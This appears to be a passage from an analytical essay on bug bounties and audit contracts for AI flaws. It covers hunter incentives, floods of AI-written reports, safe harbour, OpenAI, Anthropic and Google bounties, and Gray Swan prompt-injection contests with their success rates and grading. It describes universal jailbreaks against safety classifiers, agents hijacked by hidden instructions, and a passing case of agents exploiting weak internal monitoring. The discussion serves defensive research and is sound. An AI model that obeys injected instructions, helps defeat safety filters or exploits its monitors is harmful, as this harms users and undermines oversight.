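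Sridhar and Ng's study found that new programmes had no significant effect on existing ones. It covered more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. Some of the programmes were still private, and their invited hunters may be less likely to leave. Ng also worked for HackerOne, which would like companies to believe that new customers don't take hunters away from old ones. Still, the study used a larger dataset than Maillart and colleagues did, which is a good reason to doubt that the effect they found was general.

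Sridhar and Ng estimate that a 10% higher reward brought in only 1% to 2% more valid reports, probably because many hunters also wanted to gain experience, build a reputation or do some good. They think this estimate is somewhat low, because they couldn't measure how severe the flaws were.

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in one large programme from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the flaws reported to the programme in the following six months with those from the previous 18. The total rose by 37%, though they couldn't show that the higher rewards were the cause. Reports of exceptional quality rose by 211%, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average payment for them rose by 157%. There was no significant change in two Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same.

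Google's reviewers decided which reports counted as exceptional, so part of that increase could reflect more generous marking. But the study also found a rise in reported flaws in Google's most sensitive systems, which is harder to explain by generous marking. Experienced hunters turned to more valuable targets and a few very productive newcomers arrived, though the number of new hunters hardly changed. A developer that wants to hear about subtle flaws in an AI model should therefore probably spend its money on a few large rewards.

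This evidence all comes from a time when finding a flaw took a lot of human effort. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024, partly to avoid the effect of AI tools, which became popular for reporting bugs in 2025. If software can do the search overnight, a reward no longer has to pay for 40 hours of someone's time, so the old estimates are a poor guide to how many reports a given reward will attract now.

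### When reports became cheap to write

Hunters often had little reason to check their reports even before AI could write them. Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags addressed this in their 2016 paper *Banishing misaligned incentives for validating reports in bug-bounty platforms*. AI tools made the problem much worse. If somebody submits ten unchecked, AI-written reports an hour and one in 1,000 earns $5,000, that person makes $50 an hour on average, more than the careful hunter above. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour takes two hours to assess each report, the developer spends $200,000 on triage for every valid flaw.

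The curl project received false AI-generated reports through its bounty. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one about a function that didn't exist, with an invented record of a crash. LWN lists what the project tried. It asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl closed the bounty at the end of January 2026.

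Reports soon started arriving again, but they were much better. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that by October, AI-assisted reports were "typically accurate and correct", though too wordy. Ending the reward removed a reason to send rubbish, but AI tools also improved over those months, so it is hard to tell how much the closure helped. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) also credits engineers at the security company Aisle with using AI to find 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year.

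Even accurate reports can overwhelm a team, because somebody has to assess each one, and several people often run the same tools and report the same flaws. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a single email that the curl project received from an Anthropic scanning service on 5 November 2026. The email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which the service rated as low severity. The project had asked for the scan, but its maintainers were already exhausted. Since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them.

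Google was still paying for reports and had a worse experience. From 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting product flaws in the bounty for its open-source software (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The calculation above predicts this when a reward is available and submitting takes almost no effort.

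Google has also changed its bounties for Android and Chrome. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, it now emphasises concrete proof and short reports that contain little more than a way to reproduce the bug. Some rewards have fallen, though Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. Proof is harder to define for an AI model, which may give a dangerous answer to the same prompt only three times in 100. A developer could ask for the exact prompts and the number of attempts, then rerun the prompts itself.

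Developers can now run the same kinds of tools as bounty hunters. In July, Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) described using AI to find and fix hundreds of security bugs in Chrome. If Google's own tools would have found a bug the following week, an outside report lets Google start fixing it only a week sooner. So it makes sense for a developer to pay less for flaws that tools find easily and more for those they miss.

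GitHub, which hosts software projects, has tried to pay for quality by dividing its bounty in two. Under rules that GitHub (2026) introduced on 27 July, invited hunters earn three to four times as much as the public for the same flaw:

| Severity | Public reward | Reward for invited hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

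GitHub previously paid anyone at least $20,000 for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). To qualify for the higher rewards, a hunter now has to find one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low ones. People without a track record can submit up to four reports while they build one. In the example above, someone who sends unchecked reports would expect to make only $20 from four of them. The limit should therefore work well unless it is easy to open new accounts, as it was at curl.

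A small refundable deposit might work better. If each report required a $10 deposit, which the developer kept when the report was invalid, someone who sent unchecked reports would lose an average of about $5 per report. A careful hunter whose reports are valid 80% of the time would lose an average of $2. However, the developer would earn money by rejecting reports, so somebody else should hold the deposits.

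### The developer as judge

The developer can pay less than hunters might expect from its rules by calling a flaw out of scope or lowering its severity. Under GitHub's rules, downgrading a flaw from critical to medium would cost a hunter in the public programme $8,000 and could also keep them out of the better-paid tier. GitHub may never do this unfairly, but hunters have to trust its judgement.

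Hunters talk to each other, so a developer that treats them badly should eventually lose the best ones. If hunters came to expect a 40% chance of acceptance instead of 80%, the search in the earlier example would be worth $15 an hour. The risk of losing hunters matters less to a developer that wants the publicity of having a bounty more than it wants the reports. Such a developer could advertise a large reward, reject most reports, and then cite the small number it accepted as evidence that its model is safe.

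This is harder when a programme publishes its decisions. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that curl labels each public report according to whether it describes a vulnerability and how severe it is. Anyone can comment, and the maintainers will reconsider if an objection is convincing. An AI developer could keep dangerous prompts secret and still publish the type of flaw, the rating and the reason for a rejection. It could also pay an outside grader the same fee for every report, so that the grader wouldn't earn more by siding with either the developer or the person who reported the flaw.

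Secrecy can prevent hunters from appealing to the public. Permanent secrecy also deprives them of public credit, which can be worth a lot to someone looking for work. If that credit is worth $10,000 on top of the $25,000 reward, permanent secrecy reduces the value of the search from $42 an hour to $30. Sridhar and Ng report that hunters' interest in a programme rose dramatically when the company began to publish the flaws they found.

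When the duty of secrecy begins matters even more. If it begins with payment, a hunter can publish a report that the developer rejects, which gives the developer a reason not to reject valid reports. If it begins with submission, the developer can call the flaw out of scope, pay nothing and still keep it secret. Fair rules would let the hunter publish after a rejection or a fixed deadline, except for details that would help someone cause serious harm.

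### Safe harbour

Hunters also risk punishment for the search itself. To test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a toxin, a hunter has to send requests that the developer's terms of use probably forbid. The developer might close the hunter's account or, in an extreme case, sue. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost the hunter $50,000. The expected loss is $500, which cuts the value of the 40-hour search from $1,200 to $700. If the chance were 2.4%, the expected loss would be $1,200 and the search wouldn't be worth doing.

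Similar fears have kept people quiet about flaws in ordinary software. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top bug hunters, cited by Sridhar and Ng, nearly 25% said they had withheld a flaw because the company had no policy for receiving reports and they feared legal trouble. HackerOne sells programmes that solve this problem, so it stood to gain from this result, but the fear seems reasonable.

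A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who look for flaws in good faith and within the rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI developers for two such promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow established practice for disclosing security flaws, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. AI researchers need the technical promise because a developer's automatic filters may not be able to distinguish a careful tester from a criminal, and a tester can't finish the work without an account.

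A promise of legal safe harbour is worth much less if the developer alone decides who acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found that both Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision to their "sole discretion" in 2024. A developer with that power could protect hunters who report politely in private and withdraw protection from one who embarrasses it. Longpre and colleagues consider removing this discretion the most important condition of a safe harbour. An independent panel could decide instead, though it would need access to both the hunter's and the developer's records.

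A developer's promise also binds only that developer. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or another company from suing if a test affects its systems. The same trick often works on several developers' models, so a hunter may want to try it on all of them and would need protection from each. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, proposes that developers adopt broad programmes for reporting flaws, with legal safe harbours, and that a shared system pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect. Hunters would then not have to work out which other companies to warn.

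## What bounties for AI flaws have paid and found

OpenAI runs three bounties with very different top rewards. One pays up to $100,000 for a security hole in its products, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Another pays up to $50,000 for a way to get its models to answer a set of dangerous biology questions. The third covers other safety flaws, such as an AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page, and offered up to $7,500 when it opened in March 2026, as Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT.

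Harm alone can't explain these prices, since help with a biological weapon could do far more damage than most security holes. OpenAI may pay more for security holes partly because it has to compete with criminals and spy agencies that also buy them. Security holes are also much easier to prove. For other flaws, developers have had to invent a test, and the choice of test largely determines what a bounty can find.

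Most of the rules use the terms "jailbreak" and "indirect prompt injection". A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of requests. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email.

| Bounty | Top reward | What earns it | Who may take part |
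|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | $172,000 with bonuses | Security holes | The public |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak for set biology questions | Accepted applicants, under an NDA |
| Anthropic, model safety | $35,000 | A universal jailbreak for set biology questions | Accepted applicants, under an NDA |
| Google, AI products | $30,000 with multipliers | Mainly attacks on users' accounts and data | The public |
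| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 at launch | Mainly harmful actions by AI agents | The public |
| Gray Swan contest, autumn 2026 | $300,000, shared | Indirect prompt injections | The public |

### Proving that a flaw exists

A bounty hunter who claims to be able to read other people's chats can prove it by opening two accounts and using one to read the other's messages. A claim that a model is biased or deceptive is harder to settle, because the model may behave well on the next attempt and people disagree about what counts as bias.

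OpenAI gave a related reason for keeping model safety issues out of its first bounty in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company as saying that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google likewise left jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues out of the separate bounty it opened for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google wants people to use the feedback tools in its products for problems with content.

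A flaw can exist whether or not engineers can fix it. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know if it gives dangerous advice, even if nobody knew how to prevent that. OpenAI's objection also looks too broad now that its own biology bounty pays for jailbreaks, which are rarely discrete bugs with a direct fix.

Under the rules that OpenAI (2026) published on 25 March for its public safety bounty, an attack that hijacks somebody's AI agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This rules out flukes, but also some serious flaws. An attack that works 40% of the time would earn nothing, yet a criminal who tried it on 1,000 people's agents could expect to hijack 400.

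A success rate can cause disputes too, unless the rules fix the number of attempts. Suppose an attack works 60% of the time and a developer tries it ten times. There is a 17% chance that it will fail more than half the time, in which case the hunter will reasonably feel cheated.

Other rules depend on how much the AI adds to what people could already do. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools, and answers already available online. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only return information people can easily find with a search engine. Such exclusions seem right for a toxin recipe but work badly when a chatbot encourages a depressed user to self-harm. The same words may be widely available online, but they have more force coming from a chatbot the user confides in every night.

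Google's bounty avoids most of these difficulties by paying for consequences that are easy to verify. Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app. Multipliers for good reports can raise that to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A panel at Google reviews all the rewards.

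SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid bug hunters more than $890,000 for AI flaws that year. That was about 5% of what it paid for flaws of all kinds. Nearly half of the AI money seems to have come from one invitation-only event, held over a few days in Tokyo in April. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* credits the event with more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. Those reports are evidence about the security of AI products, but they reveal very little about how often the models deceive people or give harmful answers.

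### Fixed questions about biology

In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it was developing to identify and block dangerous scientific content. Each participant received the same ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail, so participants knew in advance what they had to achieve.

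Anthropic says 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to jailbreak its filters. None of them found a universal jailbreak or won the reward, according to JikGuard's *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system*. Even the full $15,000 reward would have come to only about $5 for each hour the group worked. Anthropic got a lot of testing very cheaply, though the filters were harder to get past because they also refused too many harmless questions.

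The next round was open to the public and ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Hunters had to pass eight levels on a demonstration version of the model. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model, and that four teams passed every level and earned a total of $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline-universal one. The other two needed several separate jailbreaks.

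So hunters did in eight days what nobody had managed in the previous two months. The comparison is imperfect because the two rounds tested different versions and the second admitted more people. Still, it suggests that a bounty nobody wins is fairly weak evidence that a system is secure.

Anthropic also reports that in its tests the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But that figure is an average over many attacks, so it doesn't show whether any one of the attacks that got through would work on every dangerous question. A bounty for universal jailbreaks pays people to look for such an attack, which would be the most useful kind to a would-be terrorist.

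Anthropic ran another round in 2025 on filters it had not yet deployed, which it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The bounty now runs continuously under the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers it elicits are. Accepted participants get free use of a model with the latest safeguards.

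OpenAI uses a similar test with fewer questions. In its spring 2026 call for applicants, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions in a new chat without setting off moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000, but did not say in the announcement how many people had taken part or whether anybody had succeeded. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had won it, or because somebody had and the result was worth more than $25,000.

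A round that nobody wins is more reassuring when a jailbreak has to work on five questions than when it has to work on ten. A jailbreak with an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, will work on all five in a single run 33% of the time, but on all ten only 11% of the time. Hunters can reduce this difference by trying again.

An all-or-nothing test can also undervalue dangerous results. Four answers out of five might be very useful to somebody building a weapon, but OpenAI doesn't promise to pay for them. It may choose to give smaller awards for partial success.

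Anthropic alone decides whether a jailbreak has revealed enough to earn a reward, and it grades the answers with an internal rubric. Hunters sign an NDA before they start. They may reveal that the bounty exists and that they are part of it, but not the questions. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one the company has fixed.

Most of this secrecy is justified. But it begins when the hunter joins, so it also covers rejected reports, and outsiders can't judge how hard the test was. An independent biologist with access to the questions and answers could settle grading disputes without making the material public.

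### Gray Swan's competitions

The security company Gray Swan runs paid competitions in which people attack several developers' models on one website. The developers supply or sponsor many of these models, so participants don't have to worry about breaking each company's terms of use. The first competition, in September 2024, offered $40,000, and winners would also get priority for jobs and internships at Gray Swan (Dziemian, *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*). Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that participants usually broke even the most resistant models within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

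Gray Swan has published detailed results for two later competitions. The first ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and covered both direct attacks in a chat and indirect prompt injections. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes it. The second covered only indirect prompt injections, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

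| | March–April 2025 | Indirect injections only |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | About $86 |
| Prize money per successful attack | Under $3 | Under $5 |

In the 2025 competition, hunters got every model to break its rules in every kind of scenario they tried. Indirect injections succeeded in about 27% of sessions, compared with 6% for direct attacks. In the second competition, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now out of date, and the hunters could see more of each agent's task than a real attacker usually could. But even a 0.5% success rate is a serious problem for an agent that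 reads thousands of emails and web pages a day, because attackers get many chances.

Most of these successful attacks weren't separate discoveries, so the figure of a few dollars for each isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's $35,000. Dziemian and colleagues removed a duplicate only if its text was identical to an earlier attack on the same model and scenario, so a hunter could succeed again by changing a few words. That may help explain why successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. In the earlier example of an audit, each flaw counted only once and new ones became steadily harder to find.

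One hunter submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. It is unclear how many flaws these count as, as with the trick that worked in three languages. One seems too few, because engineers might have to repair nine models separately, but paying for 63 would mostly reward small variations on the same attack.

When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Some of these attacks would therefore not have met OpenAI's 50% rule, even though the agent had done harm in the simulation the first time.

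### Who judges the results

In its 2025 competition, Gray Swan had tens of thousands of successes to check, too many for people to read every submission, so AI systems made the first decision. Hunters who disagreed could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes. Unlike a developer's own staff, these experts would not save prize money by rejecting a claim.

The second competition used up to two checks to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Ordinary software checked whether the agent had taken a specified harmful action, such as opening a garage door. An AI model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three questions, always including whether the reply hid the attack from the user. Every score had to be above 7 for the attack to count. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the software and two used only the AI model.

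The software check is close to the agreed test for a security hole. The AI judge's scores are easier to dispute, because a reply that scores 7 earns nothing and one that scores 8 can win money. Dziemian and colleagues chose the threshold from their experience of earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Hunters also got feedback as they worked, so some may have learned to write attacks that were better at scoring well with the judge than at fooling a person. A right of appeal doesn't solve that problem, because a hunter who is wrongly given a winning score has no reason to appeal.

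The developers helped to pay for these contests, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the second paper, which ranks their companies' models. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but several rivals were involved and the British and American government institutes received the full data, so it would have been difficult for any one developer to hide a bad result. Bounties run by a single developer have no comparable protection.

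The latest contest, again on indirect prompt injections, opened in October 2026 with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists this contest among the outside assurance tests of its new model, so developers already use competitions for outside assurance, which audits also provide.

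Attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking chatbots did in 2024, when the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract more people. If that number keeps falling, a low success rate could be partly due to fewer good attackers taking part.

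### What these bounties leave out

Someone who finds that a chatbot has given one user lethal medical advice will struggle to get paid for reporting it. Anthropic's bounty and OpenAI's biology bounty pay for methods that work on many questions about biological threats. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and Google's excludes problems with content. The most likely way to get paid is through a clause that lets OpenAI reward other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to harm and the company can take specific steps to fix them.

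*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on systems for reporting AI flaws, notes that many AI bounties concentrate on traditional security and exclude bias, unfairness and misinformation. It also lists restrictions on who may take part as a limit. OpenAI, for example, asks applicants to its biology bounty for their name, affiliation and experience. Vetting makes sense when participants will be trying to extract dangerous biological information from a model, but it also lets a developer turn away its critics.

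Hunters can only attack systems they can reach. A bounty for a public product won't reveal how much freedom a developer gives the agents its staff use before release, or how well anybody monitors those agents. Some hunters get more access. Anthropic has let them attack unreleased filters, and Gray Swan holds private contests for vetted participants who sign NDAs, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. But neither arrangement lets outsiders watch the developer's staff at work.

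These scopes also don't cover misconduct by the developer, such as skipping a promised safety test or understating a known danger in a public report. An outsider could sometimes prove this from documents, but the rules reward flaws in products. A developer is unlikely to offer $50,000 for evidence that its managers broke a promise, so a government or charity would probably have to fund that bounty.

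### Paying for bias and wider harms

Brundage, Avin and colleagues recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems, because outsiders had too little incentive to look for them and no formal way to report them. They acknowledged that AI flaws differ from security holes and that developers would have to work out how to set rewards and judge reports.

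Twitter tried the idea the following year. It had used an algorithm to crop the pictures people posted, and had already found some racial and gender bias in it. In a contest lasting about a week in summer 2021, Twitter published the code and invited the public to look for more. Entrants scored their own findings with a rubric that covered the kind of harm and how many people it might affect, and a panel of judges chose the winners. The first prize of $3,500 went to a graduate student who showed that the algorithm tended to prefer faces that looked slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned.

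The contest showed that outsiders could find social harms that a company had missed, and that a panel with a rubric could rank very different entries. But choosing the best entry is easier than deciding whether each entry deserves payment. A contest has a fixed budget and always produces a winner, while whoever runs a permanent bounty for bias has to decide how much bias qualifies for payment.

In 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, published *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* by Kenway and colleagues. The report compared bounties by design choices, such as whether they pay participants and whether anyone can join. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) later used the same choices to analyse bias bounties. These choices matter more for bias than for security, because a person whom an algorithm has treated unfairly may notice something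 that a professional hacker would miss, but is much less likely to be invited to a private programme.

One objection to bias bounties is that a single bad answer proves very little. Suppose a model recommends 50% of male applicants for a job and 45% of equally qualified women. A bounty hunter would need to test about 1,600 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual standard of statistical significance. Software could do this in an afternoon for a modest sum. It is harder to agree on how large a gap counts as a flaw, whether that means five percentage points or one. The organiser could settle this by publishing the threshold in advance, as Anthropic did when it required ten answers out of ten.

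Another worry is that companies will use bounties for cheap labour and publicity. Most participants earn nothing, and a company might point to a prize of a few thousand dollars instead of hiring people to test for bias properly. This is a good reason not to replace internal work with a bounty, but a weaker reason not to have one at all.

*AI Safety Bounties* (2023), by Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities, examines the case for rewarding evidence of more dangerous flaws. Levermore favoured a scheme in which a third party would define thresholds for dangerous abilities and pay people who showed that a model crossed them. A trial might cost up to $500,000. But Levermore was not confident that bounties would stay worthwhile as models improved, because bounties encourage more people to learn how to draw out dangerous behaviour.

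The biology bounties use something like Levermore's thresholds, and their vetting and NDAs reduce the risk that knowledge will spread. But they leave out the third party, because OpenAI and Anthropic each set the questions and grade the answers for their own models. Gray Swan's competitions are closer to the original proposal, and $300,000 in prizes suggests it is affordable. An outside organisation could run a bias bounty the same way, with a published limit and its own graders.

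## Audit contracts and bounties compared

A developer with $400,000 to spend on finding flaws in a model could hire an auditor for 200 days at $2,000 a day, or offer the money as rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. The choice affects which flaws people find and report, as well as how much the developer pays for each.

| Question | Audit contract | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of a fruitless search? | Whoever pays the fee, or the auditor if the fee is fixed and the search runs long | Hunters, though the developer still pays for triage |
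| What access do the searchers get? | Whatever the contract allows, up to an employee's | Usually a customer's |
| Which flaws can they reach? | Those in models, internal systems and the company's conduct | Those in public products that fit the rules and are easy to prove |
| Does finding nothing mean much? | Yes, if the report states where and how long the auditor searched | Not much, unless the developer publishes how many people searched |
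| Who may publish? | The auditor, within the limits of its NDA | The developer, and sometimes the hunter after a repair, a rejection or a deadline |
| Which failures are most likely? | Softened reports, and shallow searches under a fixed fee | Buried findings, and shallow searches of anything the rules exclude |

In a bounty, the developer rather than the searcher has a reason to play down a flaw. The developer usually also controls whether the public hears about it.

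A bounty can also reward people who weren't looking for flaws. Wang and colleagues distinguish professional hunters from "incidental" ones, who find a flaw while using a product for something else, and think most of Google's participants are incidental. If a bounty covered medical advice, a nurse who noticed a chatbot giving the wrong dose could claim a reward. An audit team would probably never have thought to hire that nurse.

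### An invented comparison

In the earlier example, a system has five serious flaws, and an auditor finds each at a rate of 1% per day. In 200 days the auditor expects to find 5(1 − e^−2), or about 4.3 flaws, at $93,000 each. If one of the five is in an internal system, bounty hunters can reach only the other four, through the public product. If they find three of those, and the developer pays $50,000 for each plus $50,000 in total for triage, the bounty costs about $67,000 per flaw.

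The bounty costs less per flaw, but it leaves two flaws unfound, while the audit leaves an average of 0.7. The audit costs more per flaw mostly because it searches further. The auditor would expect to find the first three flaws in 92 days, for $61,000 each, which is less than the bounty paid per flaw. The remaining 108 days cost $217,000 and yield only 1.3 more flaws, at $164,000 each. That may be worth paying if one of them is the internal flaw, a weakness in how the developer monitors its own AI agents, because the agents might exploit it even though outsiders can't.

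Which option is cheaper also depends on the number of flaws, because an audit's cost is fixed while a bounty's total cost rises with each flaw. If the system had 20 flaws and both searches found the same share as before, the audit would cost $23,000 per flaw found and the bounty $54,000. With only one flaw, the audit would cost about $463,000 per flaw found and the bounty $133,000. The audit is cheaper per flaw found if the system has eight or more flaws, so a developer that expects to find many should start with an audit.

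All these figures assume that the auditor works every day it is paid for and reports everything it finds. The next table relaxes those assumptions for the system with five flaws and also changes the bounty.

| Arrangement | Flaws found and reported | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, as planned | 4.3 | $93,000 |
| Auditor wastes half of its days on easy tests | 3.2 | $127,000 |
| Auditor leaves out a quarter of what it finds | 3.2 | $123,000 |
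| Auditor does both | 2.4 | $169,000 |
| Developer pays the $400,000 as a fixed fee, with no minimum number of days | 1.7 | $240,000 |
| Bounty, as planned | 3.0 | $67,000 |
| Hunters find half as many flaws | 1.5 | $83,000 |
| Triage costs $217,000 instead of $50,000 | 3.0 | $122,000 |

A lazy auditor is expensive because the developer pays the same fee however few flaws the auditor finds. When bounty hunters find half as many flaws, the developer pays half as much in rewards but still has the bounty's other costs, so the cost per flaw rises by only a quarter.

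Triage is the bigger danger to a bounty's budget. The $217,000 comes from applying a real increase to the invented bill. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites the platform Bugcrowd as reporting that its queue of reports grew by 334% in three weeks. Platforms have responded with deposits, caps and compulsory proof. These rules put off some good hunters as well as bad ones, and attackers don't have to follow them.

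Oyama and colleagues model that trade-off. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9, so attackers find more flaws first. If reports cost nothing to process, the rules raise the developer's total costs by 9%. The loss shrinks as triage gets more expensive, and eventually the rules save money. But triage has to be more expensive before the rules save money for companies that would lose more from an attack. A developer whose model could help somebody build a weapon should therefore tolerate a lot of bad reports before it makes reporting harder.

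### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that an unsafe system has one serious flaw, which is as likely to be found as an average flaw above. A diligent 200-day audit misses it 14% of the time, so a clean report should raise the customer's confidence that the system is safe to about 95%, from 70% before the audit. The bounty misses it 40% of the time, either because the flaw is out of reach or because nobody finds it. If nobody claims the reward, the customer's confidence should rise from 70% to 85%.

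The customer also has to guess how hard the bounty hunters tried. If there is an even chance that nobody capable took part, an unclaimed reward raises the customer's confidence only to 77%. A developer can reduce this doubt by publishing how many people took part and how many hours they spent, as Anthropic did for its 2024 jailbreak bounty. The customer has to guess how hard an auditor worked, too. If the auditor wasted half its days, its clean report would be about as strong evidence as an unclaimed bounty with active hunters.

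### What real searches have cost

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) is the best-known study of costs, but it is now dated. It covers three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, or $3,000 each. Bounties led to 28% of the patched vulnerabilities listed in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those listed in Firefox's.

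Finifter and colleagues concluded that the Chrome and Firefox bounties both compared favourably with hiring full-time researchers. SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports that the bounties cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team cost around $500. It also reports that Google paid bounties for 371 flaws in the released versions of Chrome, while its most productive internal researcher found 263. Outsiders therefore found about 40% more flaws than the best internal researcher for a similar sum, and presumably many more than an average one. But the bounty figures seem to leave out the cost of the staff who sorted the reports, and an employee can also find flaws in systems that outsiders never see.

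Walshe and Simpson's later study, *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, was less favourable to bounties. In its data, which run to January 2019 and come mostly from HackerOne, the average programme cost $83,950 a year and received 156 valid reports, about 13 of them critical. Walshe and Simpson estimated that hiring a software engineer in London would cost $65,133 in the first year, so the average programme cost more than one engineer but less than two. The study doesn't measure how many flaws an engineer would have found.

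Neither study compares a bounty with an outside audit. The closest thing to an audit is an experiment by Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They paid ten security professionals a flat $2,000 each to spend about ten hours attacking a large university's computer network. Together the ten found 49 distinct flaws, at about $410 per flaw. Most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people, and nobody found more than 13, so any one tester working alone would have missed at least 36.

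That is a reason to use more people than ordinary security tests do. In those tests, according to *Ethical Hacking for IoT Security* (2019), one or two people work for a limited time at a fixed price. Using more people doesn't require a bounty, though, as the researchers got variety while paying everyone the same fee. Had they paid only the first person to report each flaw, roughly 20 of the 69 valid reports would have earned nothing.

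Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) argues the opposite, that a few elite hunters do most of the work and companies should hire them as consultants. Trail of Bits is a security consultancy, so it would benefit if companies did this. The top 100 hunters on HackerOne did submit more than half of all reports in Walshe and Simpson's data, and SecurityWeek reports that Google and Mozilla had each hired at least three successful hunters. However, Maillart and colleagues regard hunters as complements rather than substitutes, because each can find only a limited number of flaws in one programme. A developer that hires the best hunters should probably change them from time to time.

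### How AI tools change the comparison

Lin and colleagues also tested AI agents on the same network. The better version of their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws in ten hours and scored higher than nine of the ten people. It cost $59 an hour, or about $66 per valid flaw. A cheaper version cost $18 an hour, but only six of its 11 reports were valid. Both used models from 2025, which are far behind today's.

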